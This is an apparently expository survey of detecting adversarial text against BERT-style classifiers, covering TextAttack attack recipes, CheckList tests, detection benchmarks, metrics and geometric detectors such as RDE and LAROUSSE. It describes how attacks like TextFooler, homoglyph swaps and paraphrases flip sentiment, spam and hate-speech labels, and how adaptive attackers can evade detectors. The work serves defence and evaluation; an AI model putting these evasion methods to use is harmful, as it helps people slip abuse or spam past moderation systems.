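# Detecting Adversarial Text: Local Geometry, Model Confidence and the TextAttack and CheckList Benchmarks

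## What is adversarial text, and what must a detector do?

Adversarial text is text that someone has edited so that a language classifier mislabels it but a human still reads it much the same way. Such classifiers sort product reviews by sentiment, filter spam and flag hate speech, so many people have a motive to evade them. Some researchers try to make the classifier itself more robust. Others build detectors, which are separate programs that inspect each incoming text and flag likely attacks. Some detectors measure a text's position in the classifier's internal vector space, and others measure the classifier's confidence in its label and how easily that confidence changes.

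### One synonym, opposite label

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library for attacking language models, opens with the film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, labels the review positive with 99% probability. The attack program TextFooler then replaces "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier labels the review negative with 100% probability.

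The classifier here is the victim model: the attacker tries to fool it and the detector protects it. It splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust each one in the light of the others. The vector that represents the whole text at a given layer is its embedding. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, compute it by averaging the last layer's vectors over all the ordinary tokens. In a model of BERT's usual size an embedding has 768 numbers. A final step turns the embedding into one raw score $z_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

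$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two leading classes tie. With only two classes, each has a probability of 50% at the boundary.

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. A confidence of 99% means a gap of about 4.6, and one that rounds to 100% means a gap of at least 5.3, here in the opposite direction. A single synonym therefore moved the review across the decision boundary and far into the wrong class.

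Some attacks produce a wrong prediction with much lower confidence. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) show a review whose classification changed from 71.06% positive to 50.75% negative after five small word swaps, including "congratulations" to "felicitations". A heavier rewording of a second review changed its classification from 93% positive to 58.14% negative. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, say that attackers who want to preserve a text's meaning often push it only just past the decision boundary. A detector that flags low-confidence predictions might catch the "felicitations" example, but it would miss the "spotless" one.

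### When an attack counts as a success

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a definition that covers most of the literature. Let $F$ be the victim model and $F^*$ an oracle that always returns the true label (in practice, the label in the dataset). An edited text $x_{adv}$ is a successful adversarial version of $x$ if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{adv}) \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = 1 \text{ for every constraint } i.$$

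The victim model must classify the original text correctly and change its answer on the edited text, and the edit must satisfy each constraint $C_i$. The first condition reflects the attacker's incentives, since nobody needs to disguise a text that the classifier already misses, as Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*.

The formula does not include $F^*(x_{adv})$, the true label of the edited text. Whether the edit preserves that label depends entirely on the constraints, which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and non-suspicion, which means the text must not look doctored. Their examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the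 meaning constraint, "compares thee" breaks the grammar constraint, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspicious. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone sharing a pirated document need not avoid suspicion, because the readers are complicit. An edit can also preserve the meaning but change the true label. For example, a classifier that separates modern from early modern English should change its answer when "why" becomes "wherefore".

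Adversarial edits also differ from noise because the attacker searches for changes that fool the model. TextFooler ranks a text's words by their importance to the prediction, then tries synonyms for them until the label flips, querying the victim model throughout. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) instead applied preset edits, such as "URG3NT", stray spaces and a polite closing phrase, to a few spam messages without any search, and the classifier still labelled them spam. The experiment was very small and student-level, but it illustrates the difference between preset edits and a searched attack.

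### Characters, words and sentences

A character-level attack inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters. In one example that Chai and colleagues reproduce, look-alike letters from other alphabets replace letters in the word "trash". The sentence looks the same on screen, but the classifier's label changes from hate to non-hate. An attack using such look-alikes and invisible characters cut one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. A word-level attack replaces, inserts or removes whole words, as in the "spotless" review. A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole statement, so that "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". In the studies that Chai and colleagues collect, the success rate of sentence rewriting ranges from 15.7% against one misinformation classifier to 90.7% against a hate-speech classifier.

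Most work on detection concerns word swaps. Spelling checkers can often correct character-level changes, and Bouri and Saoud say that paraphrasing attacks typically fail to keep the original meaning. But a swapped-in word such as "spotless" passes any spelling checker and fits its sentence.

### Why text is not like an image

Researchers first encountered adversarial examples in image recognition. In the best-known case, recounted by Chai and colleagues, slight changes to the pixels of a panda photograph moved a classifier from "panda" at 57.7% to "gibbon" at 99.3%, though people could see no difference. A definition by distance works well for images because a small enough change cannot alter the true class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that the model misclassifies and that lies within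 a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, written $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$.

An attacker cannot change text by arbitrarily small amounts. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless", so the attacker has to search among whole replacements, and even the smallest edit may shift the embedding a long way. Readers can also see the edit, though look-alike letters are hard to spot, and it may change the meaning of the text.

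Human studies cast doubt on how well these attacks preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of a rival, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Of the edits the researchers examined, 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

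Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and the output of nine word-level attacks. Participants put 28.14% of the adversarial texts in a different class from the original. They also disagreed with the dataset's label on about 11% of the untouched reviews, so the difference, about 17 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the edits' effect. Participants labelled TextFooler's output correctly 85.9% of the time, close to the rate for untouched text. For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that pick replacements with a masked language model, the rate was 55.4%, barely better than chance. Participants judged 60.3% of all the adversarial texts to be computer-altered.

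Attackers may produce worse text when the victim model is harder to fool. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found that only 7% of one team's samples kept the original meaning, 63% changed it, and the remaining 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those samples were aimed at a model that had already been trained to resist attacks.

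These figures affect how to interpret every detection result. If an edit turns a good review into a bad one, the classifier is correct to label the edited review negative, but a detector that flags it is still credited with catching an error. A detector may also do well on clumsy attacks by detecting their awkward writing.

### A score and a threshold

Detectors typically have two parts, as Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, set out: a function $s(x)$ that gives each text a score, and a threshold $\gamma$. If higher scores mean more suspicious, the detector flags $x$ whenever $s(x) > \gamma$. (Some scores run the other way. A density score, which measures how typical an embedding is of the training data for the predicted class, is low for suspicious texts.)

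A detector's threshold can be chosen using only clean texts, without any attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, fix a tolerable share of false alarms, say 5%, score a set of clean texts, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. But the clean texts have to resemble the traffic the detector will meet. In their tests on chatbot prompts, a threshold meant to give one detector 5% false alarms gave between 12% and 27% on real users' prompts, depending on the model.

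A detector only flags adversarial text. Robust training changes the victim model so that attacks fail, usually by training it on adversarial examples, but this can lower accuracy on clean text. When Morris and colleagues used their TextAttack library to train a small recurrent network against TextFooler, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, while its accuracy on clean text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. Certified defences come with a proof that no combination of swaps from a given synonym list can change the label, but Bouri and Saoud object that most of them assume the defender knows the attacker's list. Correction aims to recover the right label for an attacked text. For example, Chai and colleagues have a language model write several paraphrases of each incoming text and average the classifier's probabilities over them.

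Yoo and colleagues give a reason to discard adversarial text rather than correct its label. A company that mines reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from labelling an attacker's review correctly, because the opinion in it is not a customer's. Detection also leaves the victim model unchanged. Its drawback is false alarms, in which the system rejects an honest writer's text.

### Measuring a detector

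The detection rate is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a text raises both. AUROC summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

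Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, two detectors can tie on it and differ greatly in practice. A case from Yoo and colleagues shows how much. On short film reviews under a synonym attack called PWWS, their density-based detector, RDE, had an AUROC of 0.866 and a word-frequency detector, FGWS, had 0.867. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, RDE caught 54.3% of the attacks and FGWS caught 79.9%. (Their written definition of the detection rate describes precision, the share of flags that are right, but their other figures add up only if these are detection rates in the usual sense.)

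Even at a 10% false-alarm rate, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose one text in a hundred is adversarial and a detector catches 80% of attacks at that rate. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 80 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 clean texts, so only about one in thirteen flagged texts is adversarial. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection rates at strict false-alarm limits, with AUROC as a supplement.

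### Perplexity, the simplest score

Perplexity makes a convenient baseline because it ignores the victim model altogether. A separate language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each word $w_i$ a probability $q$ given the words before it. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the language model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words. An awkward synonym raises perplexity. Yoo and colleagues computed it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and flagged the texts with the highest perplexity. On long film reviews with a BERT victim model, this caught 48.7% of TextFooler's attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate, but only 27.0% of those by BAE, which uses BERT itself to pick words that suit the context. On news items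 it caught 75.7% of TextFooler's attacks. Perplexity therefore helps somewhat to detect attacks, mostly careless ones, but it also flags unusual prose by honest writers.

### What a detector needs to run

Detectors also differ in what they require of the defender. Zhu and colleagues sort the requirements into access to the victim model's internals, adversarial examples to learn from, and repeated queries to the victim model. A firm that rents its classifier through a commercial interface may see only output probabilities, which rules out detectors that use embeddings or gradients. A detector that learns from adversarial examples is tied to the attacks its builders had available. Repeated queries take time and cost money. A method called WDR, for example, deletes each word in turn and measures the change in the model's confidence, so a 161-word review, the median length in one standard film-review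 dataset, takes about 161 extra queries.

| Detector | What it measures | Model internals? | Adversarial examples for training? | Runs of the victim model per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | Fluency | No | No | None |
| RDE (Yoo and colleagues) | Density of the embedding | Yes | No | One |
| GPS (Tuck and Verma) | Embedding change when important words are masked | Yes | Yes | About 21, plus a gradient |
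| RTD-Guard (Zhu and colleagues) | Confidence shift when suspicious words are masked | No | No | Two |

The middle columns are not clear-cut, because a detector can avoid training on attacks and still need them to tune its settings. Zhu and colleagues count FGWS among the methods that need no attack data, but Yoo and colleagues list it as needing adversarial examples to tune its word-frequency cut-off.

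### Static and adaptive attackers

The other half of the problem is what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and knowledge has two parts here that are easy to run together. One concerns the victim model. A white-box attacker has its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries and look at the answers. (Papers on detection also use "black-box" for a defender in the same position.) The other concerns the detector. A static attacker targets the victim model and ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and adds a condition to the definition of success:

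$$s(x_{adv}) \leq \gamma.$$

For instance, to evade a detector that looks for texts near the decision boundary, such an attacker can keep editing after the label has flipped, until the text's embedding lies among ordinary examples of the wrong class.

Most published detection rates are for static attacks, because researchers can generate them once and reuse them. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that implies nothing about later attacks. They hold defenders to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the whole system works and keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key or fresh random numbers.

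## What can TextAttack and CheckList test in a detector?

Many detection studies take their static attacks from TextAttack, the library that produced the "spotless" example. TextAttack searches for edits that fool a given classifier, so it can test whether a detector catches attacks. CheckList, a non-adversarial testing method from the same year, checks whether a classifier handles ordinary language such as negations, typos and place names. Similar tests could show whether a detector flags ordinary writing as an attack, but detection researchers have hardly used CheckList.

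### How TextAttack builds an attack

Morris and colleagues treat an attack as a search problem and divide it into four parts:

- The transformation proposes edits. Given a text, it returns every candidate it can make, for example every version with one word replaced by a synonym, whether or not the result makes sense.
- The constraints throw out unacceptable candidates, such as those that change a word's part of speech or move the sentence too far from its original meaning.
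- The goal function sends the remaining candidates to the victim model and checks whether the attack has succeeded. It also scores near misses. In the usual case, a candidate scores higher the further it lowers the probability of the correct label.
- The search method decides which candidates to try and in what order.

TextFooler searches greedily, editing the most important words first and keeping the most damaging replacement for each. It measures a word's importance by deleting the word and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. Other search methods explore more combinations but take longer. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps a population of edited texts and recombines the best ones. Some searches of this kind took more than four days to attack 1,000 long film reviews.

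Because the parts are interchangeable, a researcher can diagnose a detector by changing one part of an attack and keeping the rest. The tightened version of TextFooler, for example, proposes the same synonyms in the same order but applies stricter constraints. In Yoo and colleagues' settings, the minimum similarity between the original and edited sentences rises from 0.84 to 0.98, and the minimum between a word and its replacement rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If a detector catches ordinary TextFooler but misses the tightened version, it was probably relying on the clumsier substitutions.

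TextAttack's ready-made attacks, called recipes, consult only the victim model, so they simulate a static attacker. To simulate an adaptive attacker, a researcher has to write a goal function or constraint that also consults the detector, which TextAttack allows. A detector's score on the standard recipes therefore doesn't measure how well it would detect adaptive attacks.

### Four attacks and the traces they leave

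| Attack | Where the edits come from | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbouring words in a vector space built to keep synonyms together | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word senses | None on meaning or grammar |
| BAE | Words that BERT suggests for a blanked-out position | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
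| DeepWordBug | Letters inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted | Total number of character edits |

All four attacks rank words by importance and then edit them greedily. They differ mainly in their edits. PWWS picks dictionary synonyms without regard to context, so the results sometimes don't make sense. *CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a detector of that name, shows PWWS changing "A warm, funny, engaging film" to "A warm, laughable, charter film". To engage a boat can mean to charter it, but that meaning doesn't fit a film review. BAE's replacements suit the sentence but may change its meaning. DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, and TextAttack's default limit of 30 character edits is high for a 16-word review.

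A detector that looks for rare words detects PWWS attacks more easily than BAE attacks, and one that looks for misspellings may catch only DeepWordBug. Results on one attack transfer poorly to another unless the detector measures something that both have in common.

The recipes are also reimplementations, and some differ from the originals. One genetic attack had a published success rate of 97% against a recurrent network on long film reviews, but TextAttack's version, which checks fluency more strictly, reached 73%. A detection study that names an attack has usually tested the library's version of it.

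The standard tests are also limited by their age, since they consist largely of methods from 2018 to 2020. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences, says that TextAttack includes only attacks developed before 2021, although TextAttack's documentation lists two recipes dated 2021.

### CheckList's grid of tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed CheckList's central idea from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities a language model should have. The paper suggests ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, order of events, negation, coreference (who "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of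 test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. Testers can write them by hand or generate hundreds from a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", which yields "I didn't love the food". Google's sentiment model failed on 76.4% of the sentences from that template.

An invariance test edits a text in a way that should not change the model's prediction, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A sentiment model fails the test when its predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.

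A directional test makes an edit that should move the output in only one direction, if it moves it at all. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive, and a rise of more than 0.1 is a failure. Neither invariance nor directional tests need labelled data, because they compare a model's predictions with each other.

The researchers ran these tests on three commercial sentiment services and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained more extensively). The table gives some of the failure rates, in per cent.

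| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
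| Add a random link or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These rates come from models of 2019 and 2020 and are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how a good average can hide a systematic fault. BERT was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in its standard test set, yet it got most of the "awful, but it wasn't" sentences wrong. In a small trial, 18 practitioners each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those with neither.

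Ribeiro and colleagues note that CheckList cannot directly test worst-case security problems. Its edits are fixed in advance or drawn at random, not chosen by a search for the most damaging one.

### The recipe called "checklist"

TextAttack contains a recipe named "checklist", which was added after the library's original 16 attacks and is easy to mistake for CheckList itself. According to TextAttack's source code, the recipe expands contractions, forms contractions, and changes names, numbers and places. A greedy search combines these edits until the label flips. The only constraint forbids editing the same word twice, since otherwise the program could expand and contract "isn't" forever.

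TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* describes the recipe as CheckList's invariance testing, but the recipe leaves out the typos and random links used in that testing. It also has no minimum functionality or directional tests, so a model could resist the recipe completely and still misread every sentence of the form "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't".

The CheckList recipe rarely succeeds as an attack. Nguyen-Son and colleagues report a success rate of 2.3% on short texts such as those in SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Colombo and colleagues tried the recipe while assembling their benchmark and dropped it because it was too weak to fool the models. This is probably partly because a nine-word sentence about a film often has no name, number or contraction to change.

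In CheckList, however, a low success rate is the desired result, because changing a place name should not change a sentiment label. The failed attacks would also be useful for testing a detector, since they include harmlessly edited texts that the victim model still labels as before, and a detector should not flag these. A benchmark that keeps only successful attacks leaves them out.

### Two detection benchmarks

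Generating attacks is slow, so Yoo and colleagues generated theirs once and published them. Producing 5,000 adversarial film reviews with the tightened TextFooler took up to 44 hours. Their benchmark covers four attacks (TextFooler, its tightened version, PWWS and BAE) and four victim models (BERT, RoBERTa and two older networks). Its four datasets contain long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2), restaurant reviews (Yelp) and news items to be sorted into four topics (AG-News). The median SST-2 review has 16 words, about a tenth as many as the median IMDB review.

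A researcher can draw the test data for a detector in two ways. In unpaired sampling, the researcher takes two separate groups of texts from the test set, attacks the first and keeps the successful results as the adversarial half. The second group, left unchanged, is the clean half. In paired sampling, the researcher attacks a single group. The successful attacks form the adversarial half and the originals form the clean half, so every adversarial text has its own original in the data.

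Unpaired sampling lets the researcher choose the proportion of attacks, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for about half. Under paired sampling, the attack's success rate sets the proportion. For the tightened TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, there was about one adversarial text to nine clean ones. The detection rate and AUROC barely changed, since neither depends on how common attacks are. But the F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. For Yoo and colleagues' own detector, it fell from 95.0% to 73.7% only because attacks were rarer.

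Unlike unpaired data, paired data also let a researcher measure how far an edit moved the detector's score, because the two versions of a review share a topic, an author and nearly all their wording.

STAKEOUT, the benchmark that Colombo and colleagues published in 2023, uses three of the same datasets (without Yelp) and two victim models, BERT and RoBERTa. It expands the set of attacks to nine. The earlier attacks only swapped words, but the additions include DeepWordBug and two others that alter characters. STAKEOUT uses unpaired sampling and again keeps only successful attacks.

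The two sets of results cannot be compared directly because the studies use different operating points. Yoo and colleagues report how many attacks are caught at a fixed 10% false-alarm rate, while Colombo and colleagues report how many false alarms occur at a fixed 90% detection rate.

Colombo and colleagues repeated each test with ten random draws. On IMDB, the false-alarm rate for two of the nine attacks varied by more than 30 percentage points from draw to draw, which they attribute to the choice of clean texts. A difference of a few points between two detectors on a single draw may therefore come from the sample rather than the detectors.

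Both benchmarks include in their clean half the texts that the victim model misclassifies without an attack. Nguyen-Son and colleagues point out that the study behind WDR, the detector that deletes words one at a time, left these texts out. They also observed that misclassified originals behave much like adversarial texts when a detector replaces their words, which suggests that omitting them makes a detector look better than it is. BERT mislabels about 7.6% of SST-2, so a detector that flagged all of those errors would reach about three-quarters of a 10% limit on false alarms from them alone.

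### What happens to failed attacks

Both benchmarks discard attacks that fail to change the label. The share discarded varies by attack, as the success rates against BERT in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark show.

| Attack | IMDB | AG-News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TextFooler, tightened | 11% | 5% | 5% |

The benchmark includes only 14 of 100 attempts by BAE on news items. The tightened TextFooler succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 SST-2 texts, too few for the researchers to test a detector on.

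Real attackers often can't query the victim model, so some of the texts they send will fail to fool it. Yoo and colleagues argue that these failed attempts can still do harm, for instance by distorting a company's count of its customers' opinions. When they added failed attempts to the adversarial half, AUROC barely changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which seldom fail, but fell sharply for BAE and the tightened TextFooler. They warn against concluding that those attacks are especially good at evading detection, since some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original text and leave little to detect.

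The drop also raises the question of whether the detectors had been detecting edits or the victim model's mistakes. In a benchmark made only of successful attacks, every adversarial text is both edited and misclassified, while nearly every clean text is neither. A detector that recognised only edits would therefore score well, and so would one that recognised only mistakes. To tell them apart, a test needs texts that are edited but correctly classified, or unedited but misclassified.

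| | Victim model is right | Victim model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody edited the text to deceive** | Most of the clean half; harmless edits from CheckList | A small part of the clean half; sentences that fail CheckList's minimum functionality tests |
| **An attacker edited the text** | Failed attacks, which both benchmarks discard | Successful attacks, the whole adversarial half |

The simplest fix is to keep the failed attacks and report them separately. Whether a detector should flag them depends on what it is used for. The company that counts opinions would want to know about them, but a moderator who only wants correct labels would find those flags a waste of time. Pooling failed attacks with the successful ones, or with the clean texts, makes an unstated assumption about whether the detector should flag them.

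### What CheckList could add

No published study appears to score an adversarial-text detector on CheckList's tests. CheckList could be used this way, since it needs only a system's inputs and outputs, and a detector's flag is an output.

Invariance tests would measure false alarms. The tester would take clean texts that the detector passes, change "Cuba" to "Canada", expand "isn't" or add a link, and count how many edited texts the detector now flags. If the victim model keeps its label, any new flag is a false alarm. If the label changes, the tester should count the text separately, because the detector has flagged a real error, though not an attack. The tester should also report each kind of edit separately, since a detector may tolerate one and react strongly to another.

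*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) found that edits chosen to trigger a detector while leaving the classifier correct reduced the accuracy of three text detectors by 20 to 71 points. Ordinary edits may also reduce a detector's accuracy, but they should do so less than in this worst case.

Research on detecting AI-written text offers a closer parallel to an invariance test. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports tests of AI-text detectors on edited human-written documents, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. Misspellings left every detector's false-alarm rate at about 1% or below. Invisible characters raised it to 98% for one detector and 62% for another, while a third stayed at zero. These detectors have a different task, so the numbers do not carry over to adversarial-text detectors, but a test on unedited human text would have missed the problem.

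Typos are the hardest case because CheckList and DeepWordBug can make the same edit. One of CheckList's invariance tests changes "thanks" to "thakns", and DeepWordBug also swaps neighbouring letters. But DeepWordBug chooses the word and the change that hurt the classifier most. A detector that flags any misspelling would do well on DeepWordBug but would also flag honest writers who type in a hurry. A benchmark with carefully spelled clean texts would not reveal these false positives. Running both tests at the same threshold would show whether the detector responds to the typo or to its effect on the victim model.

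Minimum functionality tests would supply errors that no attacker caused. BERT systematically fails on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which are fluent and contain no odd words. Using sentences from the same template, the tester could compare how often the detector flags those the victim model gets wrong and those it gets right. If the detector frequently flagged only the errors, it would be working partly as a general warning of unreliable labels. That could be valuable, but the operator should not treat such a flag as evidence that the writer was trying to cheat.

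A directional test is also possible. Undoing an attack, for example by changing "spotless" back to "perfect", should lower the detector's adversarial score. The paired data from Yoo and colleagues already contain thousands of such before-and-after texts.

Passing all these tests would still leave the detection rate unknown, and template sentences are too simple to stand in for real traffic.

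## How is the geometry around an input measured?

A geometric detector runs the incoming text through the victim model, keeps the embedding $z$, and compares it with stored embeddings of clean training texts. Some scores measure how well $z$ fits a summary of the embeddings for a whole class of training texts, such as all the negative reviews. Others use only the few training embeddings closest to $z$.

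### Distance from the centre of a class

The plain distance from $z$ to the average negative review is a poor measure of how unusual $z$ is, because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, which varied independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 among negative reviews. An embedding 2 units from the average along the first coordinate would be one standard deviation away, which is ordinary, but an embedding only 0.5 units away along the second would be five standard deviations away, which is very unusual.

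The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring in standard deviations. For a class $c$ with mean embedding $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, its square is

$$M_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma_c^{-1} \, (z-\mu_c).$$

The two embeddings in the example score 1 and 25. If the class has the bell shape of a Gaussian distribution, the formula also gives the density of training data at $z$:

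$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2} M_c(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_c + \text{constant}.$$

The detector also needs a class to measure the input against. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which applied the method to image classifiers, uses the nearest class. Yoo and colleagues use the class that the victim model predicts. These can differ when an attacker pushes a positive review just over the decision boundary. The model now predicts negative, but the review's embedding may still lie at the edge of the positive cluster, so it looks fairly typical of the positive class and odd for the negative one.

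### Why 768 dimensions cause trouble

A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and Yoo and colleagues estimated theirs from a sample of 8,000 training texts divided among the classes. The image detector uses one matrix for all its classes because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, a single class typically has too few examples to estimate a stable matrix.

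Redundancy makes matters worse. If some coordinates nearly duplicate combinations of others, there are directions in which the training embeddings hardly vary at all. Let $v_j$ be the directions in which the class varies independently (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_c$) and $\lambda_j$ the variance along each (the eigenvalues). Then

$$M_c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{768} \frac{\left(v_j^\top (z-\mu_c)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

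Yoo and colleagues found that the smallest variances in BERT and RoBERTa were around $10^{-12}$. If a clean text differs from the training texts by 0.001 in a direction with that variance, its score rises by $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or one million. The average score under a perfectly fitted Gaussian would be 768. Such small variances make the covariance matrix ill-conditioned, which means that inverting it greatly magnifies small errors.

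Yoo and colleagues derive a worst case in which an error of 0.001 in the estimated mean grows to the order of a billion. Ordinary sampling error probably has a much smaller effect, because the sample mean is most accurate in the directions where the data vary least. But rounding errors and small differences between the training texts and new ones can still dominate the score.

Some training embeddings lie far from the rest of their class, and a few lie among the other class. These outliers pull the estimated mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance, so unusual embeddings look more normal than they should.

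### How RDE repairs the estimate

Robust density estimation (RDE), Yoo and colleagues' detector, deals with the two problems in turn.

1. Kernel PCA reduces the 768 coordinates to 100. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest, including the near-constant ones. The kernel version can also follow curved patterns. It computes a similarity for every pair of training embeddings, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert z - z' \rVert^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and then extracts the 100 strongest patterns from the table of similarities. With 8,000 texts the table has 64 million entries, which is why the researchers used a sample.
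2. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) removes the outliers. For each class, it looks for the subset of embeddings whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the most compact cloud. With 4,000 texts in a class, the default setting keeps about 51% of them. Trying every subset would take forever, so the usual algorithm fits a Gaussian to a trial subset, keeps the embeddings nearest to its centre, refits, and repeats until the subset settles.
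3. For a new text, RDE computes the 100 coordinates, looks up the predicted class, and returns the density under that class's Gaussian.

Fitting takes about 25 seconds. On TextFooler's attacks against BERT on long film reviews, the Gaussian alone detected 86.3% of attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate. Ordinary PCA raised this to 89.5%, kernel PCA raised it to 96.3%, and kernel PCA with MCD reached 96.6%. Most of the gain on these attacks came from the kernel, possibly because ordinary PCA discards any movement in the directions it drops, whereas the kernel computes similarities from all 768 coordinates.

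### Depth instead of density

LAROUSSE, the detector that Colombo and colleagues introduced alongside their STAKEOUT benchmark, avoids the covariance matrix altogether. It measures depth, which is how central a point is within a cloud of data. The version it uses, halfspace-mass depth, cuts the space in two at random many times and asks what share of the training data falls on the same side as $z$:

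$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{z_i \in H\}\right],$$

where $H$ is a random half of the space that contains $z$, and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the training embeddings of the predicted class.

A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Four training points lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with cuts at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A new point at 2.4 shares its side of the cuts with three-quarters, half and three-quarters of the data, so its depth is about 0.67. A point at 10 is to the right of every cut, with three-quarters, half and one-quarter of the data, so its depth is 0.5. A point at 1,000 would also score 0.5, although its Mahalanobis distance would be much larger.

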